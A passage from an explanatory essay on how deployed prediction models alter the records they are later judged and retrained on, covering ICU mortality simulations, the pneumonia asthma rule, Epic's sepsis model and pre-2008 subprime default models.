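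Retraining can make a pessimistic prediction permanent too. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and has serious complications, so the hospital doesn't offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Using records from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO from 2020 to 2025 and they die, so the model retrained on those years predicts a 0% chance.

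A small chance difference in the data could start this process. If the original records had contained 22 such patients, two of whom survived, the estimate would have been 9%. With three survivors, it would have been 14%, and the hospital would have kept offering these patients the treatment. Once the refusals begin, the records contain no treated patients of this kind, so the 0% prediction stays calibrated and performatively stable even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them.

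### False alarms that become true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of feedback with data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The simulation assumed that when the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor believed it, the patient received palliative care and died. It also assumed that correct predictions and missed deaths did not change the patient's outcome.

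The researchers set the model's threshold so that it initially flagged 20% of survivors, then retrained it on successive batches of altered records. After each update, they reset the threshold to restore the 20% rate on the data then available. The false-alarm rate nevertheless kept rising on separate test patients with unaltered outcomes. In a logistic regression, the AUROC barely changed because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even as the cutoff for predicting death shifted towards healthier patients.

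When predictions did not affect outcomes, random-forest models updated each year outperformed one trained only once, on the earliest data. The model that was never updated did better when predictions did affect outcomes. Retraining on the latest year alone, which helps a model adapt when a hospital changes its record system, was among the worst methods because it discarded the older records that the model had not influenced.

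The simulation assumes an extreme response from doctors. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would have died anyway, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If doctors believed every prediction, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, which a real hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. When they assumed that doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate rose more slowly.

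The full-trust case is the relevant one for replacement, because a full handover removes the sceptical doctors who slowed the feedback in the other runs. Those doctors offered less protection when their trust depended on the model's measured error rate. Tying trust to the error rate helped with XGBoost models but not with random forests, because the random forests' rising thresholds made them look better on the original training data, so doctors trusted them more.

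### Successive models in intensive care

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the opposite effect, in which warnings save lives, using intensive-care records from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), covers 130,000 admissions.

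In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its use in the next. They assumed that a chosen share of its correct warnings prevented the death, and changed those patients' records from "died" to "survived". They also changed the records of 1% of the patients the model correctly left unflagged from "survived" to "died", to represent neglect of patients predicted to survive. They then retrained the model and set its threshold to flag 90% of the patients who died.

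When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, retraining the model once reduced its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model would have flagged 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three updates. Averaged over all updates, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 when half of them did.

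Vaid and colleagues criticised the earlier feedback research for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. Their results suggest that a model's performance can decline even when doctors seldom act on its predictions. The size of the decline is less certain, because the hospitals' real rates of response and success are unknown, and a fall in measured performance can partly reflect deaths that the model helped prevent.

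A model can also damage the training data for a different model. In the second scenario, doctors first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and researchers then trained a new model to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which had followed a kidney injury. The records contained 18 fewer of these 404 deaths when 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, and 185 fewer when half of them worked. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in the 5% case and to 0.54 in the 50% case. The developers of the second model might not know that the first one had influenced their data.

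In the third scenario, both models ran at once. If a doctor acted on one model's prediction, the simulation treated the other model's prediction as invalid, because the patient's condition had changed. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, only 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 5,841 did, and the share of valid and correct kidney predictions fell from 0.45 to 0.33. These figures assume that any action invalidates the other prediction, which is too strict for treatments that affect only one organ. Still, they suggest that the problem can grow from negligible to serious as doctors act on more warnings.

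### Cleaning the records before retraining

One response is to remove the doubtful cases. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked nearly as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong. Dropping only the flagged patients the model was least confident about worked worse than dropping patients at random. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025), which examines retraining after actual clinical use, also suggests that removing potentially confounded outcomes may help.

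Vaid and colleagues had less success. They tried removing patients whose doctors had acted on a warning and, separately, adding an input that marked those patients. Each method recovered only some of the lost performance. Removing the patients left few deaths to learn from, because the model had flagged most of the patients who were likely to die. Adding the input led models to rely on it too heavily.

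Both methods need a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and few hospitals keep one. They also depend on doctors ignoring some of the warnings. After full replacement, every warning leads to action, so removing the affected patients would remove everyone the model classified as high-risk. Liley and colleagues discuss a hold-out set as another remedy, in which the hospital never uses the score for one group of patients and trains later models on their data. Those patients go without any benefit the score might bring. Stripe makes the same tradeoff when it lets some suspected fraud through.

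### Prediction under intervention

Prediction under intervention estimates what would happen to a patient under each treatment, rather than under the policy that produced the data. For a fast-growing tumour in the radiotherapy example, an ordinary model predicts 40% survival, while an interventional model would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The centre could then see that withholding radiotherapy would lead to more deaths. In Haavelmo's terms, these two predictions are more autonomous than the single one.

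They are hard to estimate. Researchers can use a randomised trial of the treatment or adjust ordinary records for differences between treated and untreated patients. Adjustment assumes, as the Allegheny study did, that the records include every relevant factor, which researchers cannot test. It also requires similar patients in both groups, so a centre that has always treated everyone has no untreated patients from whom to estimate the 20%.

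Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, applied the approach to 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had surgery within six months of diagnosis. They estimated month by month how the risks of metastasis and of death from other causes depended on surgery and on each man's characteristics. They then simulated 7,090 patients who never had surgery and fitted a new model to them.

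On the simulated patients, the new model had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for a model that had ignored treatment, and calibration was similar. Ignoring treatment seems to have made little difference. But the data included only 48 cases of metastasis, too few to show clearly whether surgery prevented it. The men who had surgery also had a 61% lower rate of death from other causes. Removing the prostate is unlikely to have caused so large a difference, so surgeons had probably chosen fitter men in ways that the records did not fully capture. In that case, the simulated data would contain the same selection bias, and comparing two models on those data would not reveal it.

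### Randomising access to the model

A cluster-randomised trial doesn't require researchers to record every reason for treatment. They randomly choose some doctors, wards or hospitals to use the model while others carry on without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. They randomise whole groups because a doctor who sees the model's predictions for some patients may start to treat other patients differently. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 40% at centres using the model and 50% at the rest, so the trial would show the harm regardless of the AUROC.

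Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider randomised trials the best way to show that deployment is safe. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that these trials are the gold standard but point out that they are expensive and can take years, by which time patients, treatments or the model itself may have changed. Results from one hospital may also not apply to another with different patients or habits. If doctors in the trial can ignore the model, the trial measures the value of its advice and may provide little evidence about replacing the doctors' decisions. Researchers have nonetheless completed randomised trials of several clinical models.

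### Testing whether predictions alter outcomes

A hospital might first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes. Adam and colleagues propose measuring the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged, and comparing that share before and after deployment. Suppose the model flags 60 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway. If its predictions then lead to the deaths of 180 other flagged patients who would otherwise have survived, the share rises from 60% to 86% (240 of 280). This test needs only routine records, but any other change at the hospital over the same period could also affect the share.

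Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that assigns predictions at random. Half the cases get a prediction of 1 and half get 0, regardless of their characteristics, and the researchers compare the outcomes. If the outcome occurs in a share a of one group and b of the other, they estimate that each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

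cases, where 3.84 is the usual 5% cut-off for a chi-squared test. If one prediction leads to 40% survival and the other to 20%, N is about 40. If the figures are 40% and 38%, N is about 4,600. Even these numbers are optimistic. The formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches the cut-off, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

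Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but the test detected no effect in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

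The basic test compares averages, so it can miss predictions that help some people and harm others by the same amount. Random predictions would also be hard to justify in a hospital, where a doctor might withdraw treatment because of a forecast that had nothing to do with the patient. When an AI system fully replaces human oversight, randomising its predictions amounts to randomising treatment, so researchers would need the same ethical justification as for any other treatment trial.

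## Hospital records of pneumonia and sepsis models

Hospitals can rarely randomise predictions, so most evidence about real clinical models comes from ordinary patient records. In the field's best-known example, models trained on records of pneumonia patients from the late 1980s treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Recent records of a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals allow a more precise test, because researchers can measure the model's accuracy before clinicians reacted to a patient's condition.

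### Eight models of pneumonia deaths

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned rules. The study used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record contained 46 facts, such as the patient's age, breathing rate and whether they had asthma.

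Cooper and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Since the aim was to send people home, they counted deaths among the patients each model ranked as lowest risk. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the lowest-risk 30% had died. The eight error rates were so close that the team expected that reliably comparing a model with logistic regression would, in most cases, take hundreds of thousands of patients.

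In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues worked on the rule-learning program with the same data. The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of "low-risk" patients to die. One set of rules met that standard. It classed 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them had died.

Every patient in the data had received hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their program had learned to predict death among inpatients. Cooper and colleagues stated that using such predictions to send people home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

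The timing of the inputs was also a problem. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values could date from after the decision to admit. A model making that decision in the emergency department would not have them yet.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the asthma rule, which neither of these papers reports. Caruana had worked on the 1990s project, in which a rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

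According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) reports that this explanation came from conversations between the computer scientists and physicians. It is plausible, but the 2015 paper doesn't give figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how many died.

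Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed that the neural network had too. They could have retrained the network without asthmatic patients or removed asthma from its inputs, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home.

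Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer kind of model to the same 14,199 records. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the resulting scores, along with scores for a few pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each part separately. Its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression. It also rated asthma as lowering the risk of death, and it contained several other suspicious patterns:

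- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients received care earlier or more aggressively.
- Patients without a recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Doctors probably don't order this test for patients who seem healthy.
- Predicted risk jumped at around age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, although the jump could also be an artefact of the model.

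No one noticed the lung disease and chest pain patterns in the 1990s. A model can therefore contain several patterns that the historical policy produced, and experts may recognise only the most implausible ones.

### Whether a model ever decided a patient's care

The neural network in the asthma case was a strong candidate for a planned clinical trial because of its accuracy, but the researchers rejected it as too risky. Caruana and colleagues write that logistic regression "was used instead", but they do not make clear whether it guided any patient's care. The case is often told as if a hospital had nearly sent asthmatic patients home on a computer's advice.

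The project's other papers, including the later *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), describe tests on past records. The case is therefore good evidence that models can learn the effects of treatment as if they were facts about patients, but it provides no evidence about how often such a model harms people in use.

Ambrosino and colleagues also intended the model to advise, rather than replace, a physician who was unsure about treating a patient at home. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could have ignored a "low-risk" prediction for a patient with asthma. If the model had made the decision, the patient would have lost both the intensive care that made asthma look safe and the doctor who might have noticed the mistake.

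### Surviving in hospital and surviving at home

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue that the basic error was to apply the model to the wrong question. The model had learned to predict a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, but the project's researchers wanted to know the chance of surviving if the patient was sent home without it.

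Caruana and colleagues proposed correcting the model by setting the asthma score to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Lasko and colleagues accept that inspecting the model was useful because it exposed the problem, but they object that editing individual scores leaves the original question unchanged.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 2%:

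| Patient | Risk of death with usual hospital care | Risk of death at home | Original prediction | Prediction with asthma score set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia only | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mild pneumonia and asthma | 0.5% | 8% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Pneumonia and low blood oxygen | 1.5% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Both the original model and the edited one send all three patients home. Setting the asthma score to zero only makes the asthmatic patient look like someone with mild pneumonia. An expert could raise the score further, but the records do not show how far, because they contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. The 8% would have to come from other evidence or the expert's judgement.

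Patients with low blood oxygen are harder to protect because the model correctly treats low oxygen as a danger sign, so an expert checking for implausible patterns would find nothing to edit. The model still greatly underestimates how dangerous it would be to send them home, because the patients in the records were kept alive by the oxygen the hospital gave them.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, especially for patients with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. Inpatient records could therefore overstate the risk of treating low-risk patients at home.

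Tal describes the problem as a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the outcome physicians care about, which is what would happen to different patients if they all received the same treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues address the same mismatch in their proof that accurate models can do harm.

Deciding whether to admit a patient requires prediction under intervention, with one estimate for hospital care and one for home care. The pneumonia records could support only the hospital estimate because nobody in them had stayed at home. They therefore failed the overlap condition for every kind of patient.

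Cooper and colleagues understood this in 1997. They considered a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. Instead, they suggested randomising clinicians' access to the model. They also planned to predict outcomes under each kind of care using a separate study that included outpatients. That study would have provided the missing outcomes, but doctors would still have chosen who went home, perhaps for reasons missing from the records.

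### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to watch for sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the order could raise a patient's score and trigger a redundant alert. Lasko and colleagues call this kind of input an information leak, because treatment reveals the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

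In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong, working outside the company, published an external validation of the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

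Kamran and colleagues later measured how much of this accuracy remained before clinicians acted. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC in that study was 0.62 for all predictions made before sepsis onset, but 0.47 for only those made before treatment. An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance, so version 1 could not usefully identify sepsis patients before clinicians had started to treat them.

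Other evaluations found higher accuracy overall, including one that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and reported an AUROC of 0.83. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the gap between Epic's own results and the 2021 validation to the validation's more careful definition of sepsis. Poor accuracy at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on clinicians. Kamran and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is more direct evidence because it used the same model and outcome definition throughout.

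### Version 2 before clinicians act

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They first counted every score up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then counted only the scores up to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test. Cultures test for infection, and high lactate can indicate that organs are not getting enough oxygen.

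| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of individual predictions, looking 12 hours ahead | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Counting only predictions made before clinicians' first order, instead of all those made before sepsis onset, reduced version 2's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Version 2 therefore depends much less on clinicians' actions than the earlier study found for version 1. It also outperformed version 1 at all four health systems with both cutoffs.

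Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 198,494 encounters at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They trained version 2 on local patients and ran it without showing clinicians its scores. Under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis used in training, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

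That result is less reassuring than it looks, because under Sepsis-3 the study had already set the start of sepsis at the time clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics, so the ordinary test stopped at about the same point as the stricter one. SEP-1, a definition used for American hospital quality reporting, provides a better check because it dates sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ failure. Under SEP-1, the AUROC was 0.94, and it fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after those orders.

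The result was different for lactate orders. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first one, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They do not address this drop in their discussion, where they conclude that predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis were not significantly less accurate.

The lactate result may reflect a change in which patients were compared as well as a loss of information. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged patients really have sepsis across different thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. It tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared. If the stricter test mainly compared patients whom doctors already considered ill enough for a lactate test, identifying those with sepsis would be harder. The fall to 0.75 is still a reason to be cautious about claims that version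 2 does not depend on clinicians at all.

About two-thirds of the encounters in the study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Part of the overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore comes from separating the patients doctors admit from those they send home, which doctors already do.

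### Accuracy per patient and per prediction

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week receives hundreds. Most evaluations reduce these to one score per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with evaluating predictions as they occur. It uses data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 ran silently without local training.

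The per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. In the second method, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeated this every hour. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62.

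The per-patient method favours the model in two ways. It ignores false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also have fewer chances to set off a false alarm, because their median stay is under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common way to reduce alerts, in which each alert silences further ones for eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.53. Early false alarms often silenced the model just before sepsis began.

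Other studies found a smaller gap between the two methods. Using locally trained versions, Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 over eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so their result excludes any accuracy the model gains by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when nearly three-quarters of their cases occurred. This may explain part of the difference.

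The distinction matters more if the model replaces clinicians' judgement. At a threshold of 25, version 2 flagged about 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis in the Boston study (62%), along with about 3,830 patients who did not develop it. Counting individual predictions rather than patients, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one. When an alert only prompts a nurse to check on the patient, a false alarm takes a few minutes. If the software ordered antibiotics for every flagged patient, it would treat nearly six people without sepsis for each person with it, and would miss 399 patients who had sepsis.

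### Clinicians' suspicions in the input data

Orders for antibiotics, cultures and lactate tests are obvious signs that a clinician suspects sepsis, but hospital records contain subtler ones. A worried nurse may check a patient's temperature more often, and a worried doctor may order an extra blood test. According to Dutta and colleagues, version 2's inputs include nursing assessments, laboratory values, procedures and medication. Some of these could reflect suspicion before any of those orders, so excluding predictions made after the orders cannot remove all of the clinicians' influence.

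Lasko and colleagues call this problem informative presence. Clinicians often measure something because they suspect it is abnormal, so the existence of a measurement is informative even before anyone looks at the result. These choices also vary between doctors and between hospitals. A model that relies on them may lose accuracy when it is used at another hospital, and it could lose more if clinicians no longer made them.

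Lasko and colleagues also defend the use of such information. Radiologists want to know who ordered a scan and why because it helps them interpret the image, and a model that supports clinicians can reasonably use the same clues. The clues become a problem only when the hospital removes the people who provide them.

The pneumonia database recorded a zero both when a value was normal and when it was missing. For example, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Caruana and colleagues' model treated a missing kidney test as a sign of good health because doctors had not tested patients who looked healthy. If a hospital removed those doctors and nobody ordered the test, every patient would have a zero, and the model would lower its risk estimate for all of them.

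Version 2 of the sepsis model depends more directly on clinicians' orders. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless the patient has results from a complete blood count, a routine test. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The published AUROCs therefore omit these patients, whom clinicians had begun to act on before the model could produce a usable score.

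### A label made of clinicians' orders

No single test identifies sepsis, so researchers infer it from the record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed signs of worsening organ function and a suspected infection. They considered an infection suspected if clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and given the first of at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would therefore count as not having it, and if the model flagged that patient, the researchers would record a false alarm.

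The choice of sepsis definition has a large effect on both the number of cases and a model's measured performance. Among Dutta and colleagues' 198,494 encounters, 5,832 met the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 met a definition designed for public-health surveillance, and 2,366 met SEP-1. The same model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

If a model replaced the clinicians who order cultures and antibiotics, and no one placed those orders, the records would contain no Sepsis-3 cases, however many patients had sepsis. If the model placed the orders itself, it would help create the labels used to judge it.

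Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and clinicians recognise 80 of them. The model flags 70 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that clinicians miss. The hospital then lets the model decide who gets cultures and antibiotics:

| | Clinicians place the orders | Model places the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flags | 80 | 80 |
| Recorded sepsis cases | 80 | 80 |
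| Recorded cases that the model flagged | 70 | 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 88% | 100% |
| Actual sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The model has not improved, but its measured sensitivity reaches 100% because the 20 patients it misses are no longer recorded as sepsis cases. The hospital still records 80 cases, so monitoring only the sepsis rate would not reveal the change. Retraining on these records would train the next model to classify the 20 missed patients as not having sepsis. A patient whose organs were failing for another reason could also be recorded as a sepsis case if the model had ordered a culture and antibiotics.

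A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors to review a random sample of records, including those of patients the model had not flagged. Researchers use manual review as the standard for judging automatic definitions, but it requires staff who can still recognise sepsis.

### Records collected while alerts were live

Wong and colleagues collected their data just after the four health systems had switched to version 2, when clinicians were already receiving its alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could make the patient count as a sepsis case. The model would then seem to have predicted a recorded case it had helped to create. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy.

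Alerts could also make the model look less accurate than it is, by prompting treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicted. Together, the two influences could raise or lower its measured accuracy.

Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think it was small. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four health systems. All four had also already used version 1 alerts, and only the model behind the alerts changed.

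Both arguments have limits. If alerts lead doctors to label 50 extra patients as having sepsis and prevent it in 50 others, the overall rate stays the same even though the labels of 100 patients have changed. The historical rates also come from a period with version 1 alerts, so they do not show what the rates would have been without alerts. The comparison between versions could also favour version 2, because its alerts could influence the labels while version 1 ran silently.

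The silent studies provide a better check. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 and Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86, both within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts. This suggests that most of version 2's measured accuracy did not come from the alerts. The comparison is rough because the patients, hospitals and local training differed.

### Changes after deployment

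To show that a model has altered its own accuracy, researchers need to compare records from before and after deployment and rule out other causes. The sepsis studies do not isolate this effect. Dutta and colleagues found no change in accuracy from week to week between March and August 2024. But clinicians never saw the scores, so this shows only that accuracy was stable when the model had no influence on care.

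A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues examined live alerts based on version 1. According to Dutta and colleagues, it found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. The alerts may have saved lives, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would also lower the odds.

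Recording more mild cases can by itself make a hospital's sepsis death rate fall sharply. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases and 20 of those patients die, a death rate of 20%. After alerts begin, staff also record 50 milder cases, one of which ends in death. The rate falls to 14% (21 of 150), even if every patient has the same outcome they would have had without the alerts. A model trained on the new records would learn a lower risk of death from sepsis.

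Most published sepsis models come with little evidence about the effects of deployment. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most of which developed or tested a model on past records. The pooled AUROC was 0.91, but a comparable model in a new setting would likely score between 0.66 and 0.98.

Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently at the same time would have been the ideal design. This was not feasible because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

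## Loan records of default and credit-scoring models

Unlike the sepsis records, which come from hospitals where clinicians were still making the decisions, American mortgage records from 1997 to 2006 cover a period in which lenders gradually stopped using one kind of human judgement. Investors and rating agencies kept relying on statistical models of default during this period. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) used these records to test whether a model fitted to the earlier loans still worked on the later ones. They presented the result as a case of the Lucas critique, because the change in lenders' behaviour had also changed the link between a borrower's recorded facts and the risk of default.

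### Hard and soft information

Hard information is what a borrower can document and a third party can verify. It includes the FICO score, an American credit score that mostly falls between 500 and 800 and is higher for safer borrowers. It also includes the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. Soft information is what a lender learns by enquiry but cannot pass on in a form that others can verify. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of a borrower's job security and upcoming expenses. A loan officer might also find out that an appraiser had inflated the value of the house.

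Soft information costs money to collect, mainly in loan officers' time. A lender that keeps its loans gets this money back by avoiding bad borrowers. But from the late 1990s, lenders securitised a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to people with recent credit problems), meaning they sold them to investors, who held them in large pools. Lenders sold about 35% of new subprime loans on average between 1997 and 2000, and almost 85% in 2006.

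Suppose an interview costs a lender $500, and one applicant in ten is a bad risk whose loan would lose its holder $20,000. If the lender keeps every loan, interviewing saves it an average of $2,000 per applicant. If it sells 35% of its loans, it bears only 65% of the losses, so an interview saves $1,300 and is still worthwhile. If it sells 85%, an interview saves only $300, less than it costs. Investors will not pay extra for loans to interviewed borrowers because they cannot check what the lender learned, so the lender stops interviewing.

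The 2009 draft proves a general version of this argument. Lenders screen efficiently on soft information only if the share of loans they sell is low enough, and once the share is high enough, they can end up using hard information alone. Investors in this theory expect lenders to stop screening, so they pay less for the loans. A default model fitted to older loans doesn't account for this change in screening.

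The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes the incentive more broadly. Lenders gain from issuing loans that look good on the characteristics investors can see, even when other facts point to a weaker borrower.

### Riskier borrowers behind the same score

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with low credit scores, 80 are reliable and have a 5% risk of default, and 20 are unreliable and have a 40% risk. Based on interviews, the lender rejects 15 of the unreliable applicants. Six of the 85 loans it makes default, a rate of 7%. When the interviews stop, the lender makes all 100 loans and 12 default. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 7%, although no applicant's score or chance of repaying has changed.

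If all applicants with high scores are reliable, interviewing them makes no difference, and the model's predictions for this group remain correct. Rajan and colleagues therefore expected default models to fail mainly for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, where soft information is most useful.

They could not observe soft information directly, so they looked for signs of it in interest rates. If two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio pay different rates, the lender may have known something else about them. These two measures explained only about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, but almost 50% by 2006.

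Rates also became more alike among borrowers with similar scores. Their standard deviation fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600, but by only about 0.05 for higher scores. Lenders were standardising mortgage contracts at the same time, which could have narrowed the range of rates by itself, but there is no obvious reason it would have done so more for low scores. The pattern also remained when Rajan and colleagues allowed for changes in other contract terms.

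### A default model fitted to 1997–2000 loans

For the main test, Rajan and colleagues used a database that covered more than 90% of the subprime loans sold to investors. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted default within 24 months, using home-purchase loans issued between 1997 and 2000. Its inputs were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment and how fully the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then used the same coefficients to predict defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006.

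The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. For loans issued in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, as the theory implied.

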